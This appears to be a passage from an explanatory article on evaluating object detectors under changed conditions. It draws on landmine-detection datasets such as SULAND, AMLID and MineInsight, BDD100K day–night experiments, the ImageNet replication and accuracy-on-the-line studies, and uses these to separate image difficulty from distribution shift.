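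The builders also had to decide when a damaged bomb stops being a target. Without its nose and fins, a 9N235 is a metal tube. They chose not to detect bare tubes because an online search would return too many ordinary pipes. Deminers, however, would probably want an alert for every bare tube.

Harvey and LeBrun warn that their scores depend entirely on a test set that outsiders can't inspect. They explain that publishing it could reveal sensitive locations, endanger mine-clearance operators or supply material for misinformation, and they propose certified test sets under independent oversight. In the meantime, developers could publish the hits and misses for each source, terrain and lighting condition without revealing locations.

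### The Binghamton study of butterfly mines

The PFM-1, called the "butterfly mine" for its shape, is a Soviet plastic mine about 12 centimetres wide that spins down from the air like a maple seed. In *Deep Learning and Multiview-Based Detection of Scatterable PFM-1 Landmines* (2026), Karwandyar, Pingel and Nikulin at Binghamton University in New York State trained YOLO models to find it. According to a summary by the security company Red Sky Alliance, they took more than 5,800 pictures of an inert mine around the campus, on bare ground, gravel, short grass, light snow and plant litter. For a separate test, they photographed the mine and some 3D-printed replicas in new places with different cameras.

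One model learned only the mine, while the other also learned the everyday objects in COCO. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *AI landmine detection reveals bigger problems in computer vision testing*, gives these results:

| Model | Precision, original collection | Recall, original collection | Precision, separate collection | Recall, separate collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine only | 57% | 93% | 74% | 24% |
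| Mine and COCO objects | 94% | 85% | 80% | 14% |

The abstract of the paper, published in *Geomatics*, confirms the separate test's results of 74–80% precision and 14–24% recall. It gives 78–91% precision and 76–88% recall for validation images from the original collection, across several versions of the model. Some figures in the table fall outside those ranges, presumably because they come from a different part of the original collection.

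The mine-only model had higher precision in the new places, even though it missed three-quarters of the mines there. Reporting only precision would have made the model appear to work better in those places. Precision may have risen because the model drew fewer boxes, or because more of the new pictures contained a mine.

Low recall is less damaging here than it would be in clearance. Binghamton University (2026) describes the method as a first pass to find out whether an area might be mined. A detector with a 14% chance of finding each visible mine has a 95% chance of finding at least one in a field of 20, and a 53% chance in a field of five. These figures assume that misses are independent, but tall grass could hide every mine in a field at once.

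### How well replicas stand in for mines

The Binghamton models found replicas slightly more easily than the inert mine. Rock-Torcivia reports precision, recall and mean average precision of 75–80% for replicas and 60–70% for the inert mine. These recalls can't come from the same test as the 14–24% recall, because the recall for a mixed set always lies between the recalls for its parts. The comparison still suggests that testing on replicas can make a detector look better than it is.

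Karwandyar and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the paint may not match exactly, and the inert mine has a Cyrillic letter cut into it to mark it as a training device. The letter is a puzzling explanation, because a model that had learned to rely on it should do better on the inert mine than on replicas without it. The letter is still a concern because live mines don't have it, so a model that relied on it could do well on every inert mine in a test and then miss live ones.

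*Joint Fusion and Detection via Deep Learning in UAV-Borne Multispectral Sensing* (2023) acknowledges that its staged scenes were far from a natural minefield, because ageing, corrosion and burial take a long time and are hard to reproduce.

Replicas are still the only practical way to put many targets in many places. Red Sky Alliance says the plastic for one PFM-1 copy costs about a dollar, and DroneXL (2026) reports that researchers working with Belgium's Royal Military Academy scattered more than 110 of them across varied terrain and vegetation. Testers should tag each target as a replica or an inert mine and score the two groups separately. VFRAME's test set was large enough for separate scoring, with 606 objects from replica-only images and 727 from images of inert bombs.

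### SULAND and the swapped labels

Vivoli and colleagues released SULAND in 2024 as a public test of whether mine detectors work in a new country. It contains video frames of imitation PFM-1 mines and imitation PMA-2 mines, which are star-shaped. The training images show the mines on grass and gravel in Italy, in sun, cloud and shadow, and a separate set shows them in the United States.

In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) checked all 33,771 images by hand and found so many errors that they relabelled the whole dataset. In the Italian training images, they removed 1,930 of the 5,510 original boxes and added 3,134 new ones. In the American images, the original labels swapped the names of the two mines, so a detector that correctly identified a butterfly mine got no credit.

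They measured the effect of these errors by training and testing YOLOv8 models with the old and new labels. The scores are mean average precision on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over five model sizes.

| Labels used for training | Labels used for testing | Italian test images | American images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 69.4 | 10.1 |
| Old | Old, with the two names corrected | – | 35.0 |
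| Old | New | 60.4 | 38.4 |
| New | New | 87.5 | 42.9 |

With the old labels, the models seemed to fail almost completely in America. Correcting the two names more than tripled their score, although the detections were the same. Errors in the Italian labels, by contrast, had narrowed the gap between the countries by lowering the Italian score. The gap was 59 points with the old labels, 34 with only the names corrected, and 45 with the new labels throughout. A large gap can therefore come from labelling mistakes, and correcting only one of them may still give the wrong figure.

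Lekhak and colleagues then trained 35 detectors on the corrected Italian images. All of them did worse in America, but by very different amounts:

| Detector | Average precision, Italy | Average precision, America | Recall, Italy | Recall, America |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR, large | 88.0 | 79.9 | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 86.5 | 74.6 | 78.5% | 57.5% |
| YOLO11, large | 90.6 | 52.9 | 84.3% | 43.0% |
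| YOLOv12, small | 90.8 | 47.0 | 84.7% | 39.7% |
| RT-DETR, extra large | 78.8 | 18.7 | 70.2% | 18.4% |

The small YOLOv12 was the best of the 35 models in Italy, but in America it found only 40% of the mines. Faster R-CNN, a much older design, did far better there than any YOLO model. Lekhak and colleagues did not test why. Larger input images might have helped Faster R-CNN, but RF-DETR did better still with smaller images than the YOLO models used. RF-DETR may have benefited from building on DINOv2, one of the large pretrained models behind the improved night scores on ACDC.

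Some of the lost recall may come from the threshold. Lekhak and colleagues chose each detector's threshold on Italian validation images and kept it for the American ones, as a user without labelled local images would have to. Precision is harder to compare between countries, because 81% of the American images contain a mine, versus 27% of the Italian test images.

The American set is also effectively smaller than 4,436 images, because its images come from only ten groups of frames. If each group is a separate video and the correlation within a video is 0.2, as in the earlier drone example, the set carries as much information as about 50 independent images. RF-DETR's 27-point lead over the best YOLO model is probably too large to be due to chance, but smaller differences between detectors could easily change with ten new videos.

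SULAND can't show what caused the losses because the vegetation, slope, camera angle, distance and colour of the mines changed along with the country. Lekhak and colleagues call for test sets that vary one condition at a time.

### Equal shares of season, time and height in AMLID

Gallagher and Oughton (2025) released AMLID, a dataset of drone images that comes close to such a design. They laid 21 inert mines on the ground at a site in Kansas and flew over them in January and May, after sunrise, at noon and before sunset, at heights of 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres. The test set has 55 images for each of the 24 combinations of month, time of day and height, or 1,320 in total. By contrast, 84% of the training images come from May.

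The drone carried a colour camera and a thermal camera. Gallagher and Oughton blended each pair of pictures in 11 proportions, from pure colour to pure thermal. Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025), in *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, explain that the 55 images in a cell are five scenes in 11 versions, so the test set has 120 different scenes. The 11 versions are useful for comparing blends but add almost no evidence about a season or a height.

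The researchers measured the light in each session and tested 27 YOLO models on all the images. The scores below are averages over the models, the blends and four types of mine.

| Session | Light | Ground temperature | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| January, after sunrise | 3,716 lux | −10.9 °C | 47.6 |
| January, noon | 36,300 lux | 8.5 °C | 46.7 |
| January, before sunset | 5,498 lux | 2.8 °C | 50.8 |
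| May, after sunrise | 11,500 lux | 21.4 °C | 36.1 |
| May, noon | 83,600 lux | 33.5 °C | 29.3 |
| May, before sunset | 31,300 lux | 34.4 °C | 35.4 |

Scores were lowest at noon in both months, so more light did not mean better detection. The light at noon in January was close to that before sunset in May, but the January score was 11 points higher. Most of that difference must come from something other than the amount of light, such as vegetation or ground temperature, which affects the thermal images. But each session has only 20 scenes, so a gap of a few points between two times of day means little.

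The drone's height had a larger effect. The average score fell from 65.1 at 5 metres to 25.4 at 20 metres. For small plastic mines, which are designed to injure people on foot, it fell from 44.7 to 7.1. Comparing two terrains would be misleading if the drone flew higher over one of them, so mine datasets need a tag for height as well as light.

YOLOv11, the best family of models, has a headline score of 86.8 but scores only 70.3 on the easiest type of mine. An average can't exceed all of its parts, so the two figures must come from different calculations. Comparing scores within one breakdown, such as between heights, is therefore safer than comparing them with the headline score.

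### Cans, bottles and crisp bags in MineInsight

*MineInsight* (Malizia, Hamesse and colleagues, 2025) added labelled decoys. The researchers placed 15 types of inert mine and 20 everyday objects, including drinks cans, bottles and crisp bags, along three tracks of about 15 metres each, then drove a robot with several cameras past them. Leaves and plants hid many of the objects so well that annotators could hardly see them. The researchers therefore marked each position for a first drive and used the robot's measurements to compute where the object should appear in later drives. Annotators adjusted the resulting boxes by hand. Like the clear photographs in ACDC, this method let annotators label targets they would otherwise have missed.

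The robot recorded the first track in the early afternoon, the second later in the afternoon and the third at twilight, so track and time of day are confounded. The third track also has the densest vegetation. It has no colour pictures because the colour camera failed, although other cameras worked. Malizia and colleagues call this recording "nighttime" in their summary and "twilight" in their description.

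They also trained a YOLOv8 model on SULAND and ran it on MineInsight, where it produced no reliable detections. The terrain differed between the datasets, and only one of MineInsight's 15 mine types, the PFM-1, appears in SULAND. The experiment also predates the corrected labels, so faulty bounding boxes in the training data may have caused part of the failure.

### Which cells the public datasets fill

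The search team's grid suits this task if three kinds of terrain replace the city, forest and farmland. The table shows which cells have colour images in SULAND, AMLID or MineInsight, the three largest datasets in Lekhak and colleagues' list of mine datasets. "Decoy" means a labelled decoy, and "none" marks a cell with no colour images in any of the three.

| | Day, decoy | Day, no decoy | Dusk, decoy | Dusk, no decoy | Night, decoy | Night, no decoy |
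|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel | **None** | SULAND | **None** | **None** | **None** | **None** |
| Grass and other open land | **None** | SULAND, AMLID | **None** | **None** | **None** | **None** |
| Forest floor | MineInsight | MineInsight, in frames without an everyday object | **None** | **None** | **None** | **None** |

Fourteen of the 18 cells are empty, and the smaller datasets in the list don't seem to fill them. AMLID's early and late flights count as day because even the darkest took place at more than 3,700 lux. SULAND's pictures contain rocks and branches that a detector might mistake for mines, but these aren't marked with bounding boxes.

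Not every empty cell needs filling. A team that flies a colour camera only by day can give dusk and night a weight of zero. The two empty daytime cells matter more, because gravel, grass and litter are all common. A team could fill them by laying the same replicas, cans and bottles at ten gravel sites and ten grassy ones. At each site, it would photograph the replicas with and without the litter, then the litter alone, all from the same height and in similar light. Ten replicas at each site would provide 100 targets per cell, and an inert mine among them would show whether the detector finds replicas more easily than a real mine.

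## What a gap between conditions shows

Suppose the search team's detector finds 95% of the people by day and 70% at night. We need four assumptions to conclude from this 25-point drop that the detector fails to generalise, meaning that it can't apply what it learned in daylight to the dark. The drop doesn't establish any of these assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
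| The drop is real | Chance, wrong tags or faulty labels produced it | Compute margins of error and recheck the labels |
| Only the light changed | The night images also show other places, cameras or weather | Photograph the same places by day and at night |
| The detector had hardly trained on night images | The "daytime" training set contains some | Count the dark images in the training set |
| Night images are no harder in themselves | Even a detector trained at night misses people in the dark | Train a second detector on night images |

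Simulators make it easier to change only the light. *2PCNet* (2023), a study of adapting detectors from day to night, used only clear-weather day and night scenes from a driving simulator. But night images can be harder for any detector, even when only the light has changed.

### Splitting the drop into difficulty and shift

Suppose the team trains a second detector of the same design on night images, and it finds 85% of the people at night. Writing $A_{\text{day}\to\text{night}}$ for the score of a detector trained by day and tested at night, the team can split the drop in two:

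$$\underbrace{A_{\text{day}\to\text{day}}-A_{\text{day}\to\text{night}}}_{95-70\,=\,25}=\underbrace{A_{\text{day}\to\text{day}}-A_{\text{night}\to\text{night}}}_{95-85\,=\,10}+\underbrace{A_{\text{night}\to\text{night}}-A_{\text{day}\to\text{night}}}_{85-70\,=\,15}$$

A detector trained on night images still loses 10 of the 25 points, so those 10 reflect the difficulty of the images. The other 15 are the effect of distribution shift, because training on night images recovers them. Adding night images to the training set could therefore recover about 15 points, but the other 10 probably require a lamp, a thermal camera or a better kind of detector.

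The calculation assumes that the two detectors were trained with about the same number of images and labelled people, equally accurate labels and the same amount of tuning. If the team had only a few night images to train on, the second detector might find just 75% of the people at night. The same formula would then give 20 points of difficulty and 5 of shift, even though the night conditions and the first detector were the same as before.

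Most detectors start from a model already trained on a large collection of photographs, which probably includes some taken at night. If it does, the split measures only the effect of the final stage of training.

### A day and night comparison on BDD100K

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2018) ran the experiment needed for this split in *BDD100K*, the paper that introduced their driving dataset. They trained Faster R-CNN once on 30,000 daytime images, once on 30,000 images from other times (mostly night) and once on 30,000 images drawn at random. The scores are average precision from 0 to 100 under COCO's rules, which use overlap thresholds of 0.50 and stricter.

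| Training images | Tested on daytime images | Tested on images from other times |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 30.6 | 23.6 |
| Other times | 25.9 | 25.3 |
| Random mix | 29.5 | 26.0 |

The day-trained detector loses 7.0 points after dark. According to the formula, 5.3 of those points come from difficulty and only 1.7 from shift. The detector trained without any daytime images did slightly better on daytime images than on the kind it was trained on, which also suggests that the daytime images are easier.

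Yu and colleagues also trained one detector on city streets and another on non-city scenes, again with 30,000 images each. On non-city scenes, the city detector scored 26.5 and the non-city detector scored 24.3. The same formula gives a shift of −2.2 points, which is strange because it would suggest that unfamiliar images improved the score.

A more likely explanation is that a detector learns less from 30,000 images taken outside the city. In the BDD100K test images counted in the previous sections, daytime city images contain 2.9 people on average, while daytime highway and residential images contain 0.5. Night city images also contain fewer people, with an average of 1.1. The night-trained detector therefore probably scored lower than it would have if its training images had contained as many people as daytime city images, and the figure of 1.7 points for shift is probably too low.

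The daytime column allows a rough correction for poorer training images. The night-trained detector trails the day-trained one by 4.7 points by day and leads it by 1.7 at night. If poorer training images lower its score equally in both tests, the effect of unfamiliarity is the average of these two figures, 3.2 points, which leaves 3.8 for difficulty. For city and other scenes, the same correction turns −2.2 into 1.2. Yu and colleagues give no margins of error, so the decimals may not be reliable, but difficulty seems to account for at least half of the night drop.

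The share of a gap that comes from unfamiliarity can be very different in other datasets. Training on ACDC's own images tripled one model's night score, so unfamiliarity mattered far more there. The driving benchmark in *Large Self-Supervised Models Bridge the Gap in Domain Adaptive Object Detection* would suit a new comparison because it has similar numbers of training images from clear days (19,395) and clear nights (18,310).

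### When there is no equally trained second model

Few teams have enough images from a difficult condition to train a full second detector. Koh and colleagues faced this problem with every dataset in WILDS. Instead, they usually replaced part of the training set with images from the test condition, kept the total the same, and scored the model only on that condition.

Koh and colleagues use a detector that counts heads of wheat to explain why a gap between conditions may not measure the effect of the shift alone. The detector is trained on fields in Europe and used in North America, but wheat grows more densely in some regions, and dense wheat is harder to count anywhere. Comparing the detector's European and North American scores would mix this difficulty with the effect of the shift. Instead, they compared two detectors on the unfamiliar fields. The one trained with some images from those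 regions scored 63.3%, and the one trained without them scored 49.6%. Denser wheat can't explain the 13.7-point difference, because both detectors were tested on the same fields.

Koh and colleagues warn that a model trained on a mixture may do worse than a specialist, because it has to handle both conditions, and so make the shift look too small. In BDD100K, however, the randomly mixed training set gave the best night score, 26.0, which puts the shift at 2.4 points by the simple formula. *2PCNet* treats a detector trained on labelled night images as an upper limit, but this result shows that a mixed training set can do better.

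If the team has only a few night images, it can still find a minimum for how much of the gap comes from a lack of night training. Suppose it swaps 500 night images into the training set, and recall on other night flights rises from 70% to 78%. That lack then explains at least 8 of the gap's 25 points, though more night images might have recovered more.

Random assignment can replace the second model when there are many places. The WILDS camera-trap data has over 200 cameras in its training set, and cameras were assigned to training or testing at random. Neither group should be much harder than the other, so Koh and colleagues compared the model's scores on them directly, which were 47.0 at familiar cameras and 31.0 at new ones. The smaller Terra Incognita study had ten cameras in one group and nine in the other, so one group could easily have been harder by chance.

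Testing a model trained on neither condition can also reveal a difference in difficulty. Plain CLIP, for example, scored a few points lower on the second group of those cameras. Without such a comparison, the cause of a gap is unclear. Binghamton's butterfly-mine detector had lower recall in new places, but we can't tell how much of the drop came from those places being harder and how much from their being unfamiliar, because no detector trained there was given the same test.

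### The ImageNet test set, rebuilt

In 2019, Recht and colleagues showed that a test set's difficulty can change substantially even when nobody intends to change the conditions. To find out why models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the rebuilt ImageNet test set, they looked at how they had selected its images.

The candidate images came from Flickr, the photo site that had also supplied ImageNet. At least ten online workers judged whether each image showed the named object. The share who said yes is the image's selection frequency. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same candidates, removing wrongly labelled images by hand.

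| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the selection frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Take images that at least 70% of workers selected | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take the images that most workers selected | 93% | +2.1 points |

Changing the selection rule moved the average score by 14 points, although the source and the classes stayed the same. Recht and colleagues therefore attributed the drop to slightly harder images.

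They had first suspected that years of competition had fitted the models to the old test images. In that case, the newest models should have lost the most. Instead, old and new accuracy lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy}=1.11\times\text{old accuracy}-20.2$$

A model with 60% accuracy on the old images gets about 46% on the new ones, and a model with 80% gets about 69%. The more accurate model loses fewer percentage points, and the ranking of models hardly changes.

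Recht and colleagues offered a simple model of how harder images could produce such a line. Each classifier has a skill $s$ and each image a difficulty $\tau$, and the classifier is right with probability $\Phi(s-\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve. If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the accuracy $\alpha$ satisfies

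$$\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)=\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}$$

The transformed accuracy on each test set is a linear function of skill, so the two transformed accuracies are linear functions of each other. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so if the new images lower every transformed score by 0.5, a classifier at 90% falls to 78% and one at 70% falls to 51%. Recht and colleagues stress that this is an illustration, not the proven cause. It shows that a large, regular drop can occur even when the new test set contains no unfamiliar kinds of image.

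The new images were harder than their selection frequencies suggested. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced this to the small number of workers per image. Suppose 90% of workers would select a clear picture and 50% a confusing one. With ten workers, a confusing picture still has a 5% chance of getting at least eight votes. If 80% of the Flickr candidates are confusing, about 19% of those with at least eight votes will be confusing too. ImageNet's builders had already filtered their images, so suppose only 20% of those are confusing. Then about 1% of the ImageNet images with at least eight votes will be confusing. The selected Flickr images are therefore harder as a group than the selected ImageNet images, even though both met the same threshold.

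Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, who selected the original images 85.2% of the time and the new ones 80.7%. After correcting for this difference, only about 3.6 (±1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained.

The search team could make the same mistake if it matched day and night images by asking a few people to rate how visible the person in each image is. Some night images would get high ratings only because their raters were generous. The team should choose the images with one set of ratings and use a second set to compare their difficulty.

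### When the line breaks

If the line held everywhere, the team could choose the best detector by day and expect it to be the best at night too. Miller, Taori and colleagues tested this idea with more than 3,000 models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They used $R^2$ to measure how well a straight line fits the transformed accuracies, where 1 is a perfect fit and 0 means no linear relationship.

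| Familiar and unfamiliar images | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| ImageNet, original and rebuilt | 0.996 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10), clean and with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, earlier and later years | 0.984 |
| Rendered household objects, with changed lighting and texture | 0.975 |
| Camera traps, models that had first trained on ImageNet | 0.881 |
| Camera traps, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |

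Models' accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar images can fall on a perfect line even when every model does much worse on the unfamiliar ones. Miller and colleagues found that artificial noise weakened this relationship, and that it nearly disappeared for tissue slides from a new hospital. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one.

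A strong correlation between accuracy in two conditions can also hide images on which the ranking reverses. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained nearly 3,000 classifiers on three camera-trap locations from Terra Incognita and tested them on 6,122 images from a fourth. Accuracy at the familiar locations and accuracy at the new one had a correlation of 0.89. They then used an optimisation program to search the new images and found 1,000 on which the correlation was −0.77, meaning that the classifiers that did best at the familiar locations tended to do worst on those images.

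In the examples shown, the images in the subset have half-hidden bobcats or infrared light, while those left out show bobcats in the middle of the frame in daylight. Perhaps the better classifiers had learned to rely on features that daylight pictures share. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the reversal, because among the images that most classifiers got wrong, the correlation was close to zero.

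A search for the worst subset is bound to find a bad one, so Salaudeen and colleagues guarded against flukes by choosing the images with one group of models and measuring the correlation with another. Their method doesn't show what the images have in common. When they asked AI models to describe the difference, the answers included frost and motion blur but were inconsistent. Tagging images for infrared light and hidden animals would allow a direct test of those conditions.

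Researchers have proposed several reasons why the line appears in some tests but not others. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many benchmarks show it because they leave out the changes in background and other cues that would lower the accuracy of a model relying on them. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship. The kind of shift also matters. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026), accuracy on familiar images was the best predictor of accuracy on artificially damaged ones, but a poor predictor when the classes changed.

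The team therefore can't rely on daytime scores to choose a detector for use at night, just as scores from Italy predicted poorly which of the SULAND mine detectors would do best in America.

### Measuring difficulty by viewing time

People offer a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on any model's training. In their 2023 comparison of ImageNet with ObjectNet, Mayo and colleagues measured it by flashing cropped images on a screen:

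1. A viewer saw an image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds.
2. A patterned picture replaced it, to stop the viewer from continuing to process the image.
3. The viewer chose the object from a list of 50 names, with no time limit.
4. Seven people saw each image at each duration, and nobody saw the same image twice.

An image's minimum viewing time is the shortest duration at which most viewers name the object correctly. Easy images show typical examples of an object, while hard ones are often poorly lit or show the object partly hidden. Mayo and colleagues found that nearly 90% of performance on these benchmarks comes from images that are easy for people. A high overall score is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles hard images, on which most models did much worse. People in the laboratory named almost every object when they had 10 seconds, so the hard images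 were still readable.

The gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet widened as the images became harder. A test set of mostly easy images can therefore understate the effect of a shift on hard ones. Mayo and colleagues suggest that test sets contain mostly easy images partly because labelling by quick consensus tends to remove those on which people hesitate.

The search team could use viewing times to compare day and night images of similar difficulty. Testing a few hundred images costs hundreds of dollars. But people and models don't always find the same images hard. In the SNAP laboratory study, models could recognise objects in dark pictures where people could only guess. Cropping the images also removes the task of finding a small person in a large forest, which is most of the difficulty for a drone.

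### Models trained on billions of web images

Splitting a drop into difficulty and shift requires knowing what the model trained on. Outsiders usually don't know this for models such as CLIP, which learned from hundreds of millions or billions of web images. If such a model does well at night, it may have learned to recognise people regardless of the light, or it may just have seen millions of people photographed at night.

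The strongest evidence that familiar images matter comes from controlling the training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) separated natural photographs in LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, from renditions such as drawings and paintings. When versions of CLIP were trained on only one kind and tested on the other, their performance fell to about the level of models trained on ImageNet. CLIP's usual success with drawings therefore seems to depend on having trained on drawings. The experiment tested style rather than lighting, but someone could test lighting the same way by removing night photographs from the training set.

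Other findings suggest that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. According to *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, earlier studies found that models do better on images that resemble their training data, but this effect is limited after further training for a particular task. Mayo and colleagues also found that larger versions of CLIP improved on both easy and hard images, while most other model families improved mostly on easy ones. They don't know why, but CLIP may generalise better, or its training set may contain more hard images.

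A good result on a public test set does not establish robustness either. When Salaudeen and colleagues tried image-text models on the Terra Incognita subset, the reversal disappeared and the correlation was 0.84. They warn against reading this as robustness, because the locations meant to be familiar may be as unfamiliar to these models as the new ones, or the models may have trained on all of the images, since the dataset is public. In Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, Salaudeen criticises the broader assumption that training on very large datasets guarantees accurate results in deployment.

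If the team takes its test pictures after a model's training ended and keeps them offline, the model can't have memorised them. It may still have trained on thousands of pictures of similar forests at night. That familiarity helps users as long as the forests where they use the model are similar too.

### Rendered scenes for web-trained models

A computer can render objects in situations that people rarely photograph, and change one factor at a time. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset*, Leinberger (2026) used the game engine Unreal Engine 5 to build such a test, with five factors, for models including CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3.

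| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Viewpoint | Front, back, left, right, top |
| Material | Original, camouflage, glass, noise pattern, titanium, wood |
| Light | Red, blue, green, yellow, dim |
| Background | Plain desert, rocky desert, forest hills, living room, basement |
| Fog | Present or absent |

The objects range from baskets and microphones to fighter jets. In a second dataset, the same objects have plain plastic surfaces in nine colours, to test how much the models depend on an object's usual texture.

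All the models did much worse on the rendered images than on natural photographs. On average, the two datasets were about as hard as ObjectNet. ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet, had the largest drop, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 had much smaller drops. This is some evidence that web-trained models can handle unusual scenes, although their training sets probably also contain pictures from computer games.

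Even the better models had trouble with objects seen from above, which is a concern for anyone planning to use one on a drone. Testers could easily miss this problem if they varied only the location and lighting. Further training on ImageNet also made the models rely more on the background, so a web-trained model can lose some robustness when a team adapts it to a narrower task.

Dim light gave the best results of the five kinds of light, but this doesn't show that the models work well at night. A rendered scene can be dim without the noise and motion blur of a real night photograph, and the other four lights were strongly coloured. The overall drop from photographs to rendered images is also hard to interpret, because the artificial look may cause much of it. Comparisons within the rendered set are more informative, because all its images have that look.

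### When a score is useful without its cause

The search team's detector misses 30% of the people at night. That score is enough for the team to decide that rescuers must also search on foot, even if the team doesn't know why the detector misses people, provided the test images resemble the nights on which the team will fly. The team can also use night scores to choose between two detectors for night flights, or to notice that a software update has made one of them worse.

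Some methods estimate a detector's score without labels and without explaining it. *Bounding Box Stability Against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization Across Environments* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes one that runs a detector twice on the same images, the second time with some of its internal signals randomly switched off. If the boxes hardly move, the detector is probably accurate on those images. On ten vehicle datasets, where the true mean average precision ranged from 25 to 41, the method's predictions were typically off by about 2 points. For pedestrians, it was only slightly better than a method based on the detector's confidence.

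A team could use such an estimate to decide where to collect labelled images first. But they can't tell from low stability, or from a low score, whether the images are hard or unfamiliar to the model.

The team needs to know the cause of the drop when it has to choose between more training images and a thermal camera, or predict how the detector will perform somewhere new. If most of the drop comes from distribution shift, the detector may also do badly in fog or snow, and the team should test it in those conditions before flying in them.
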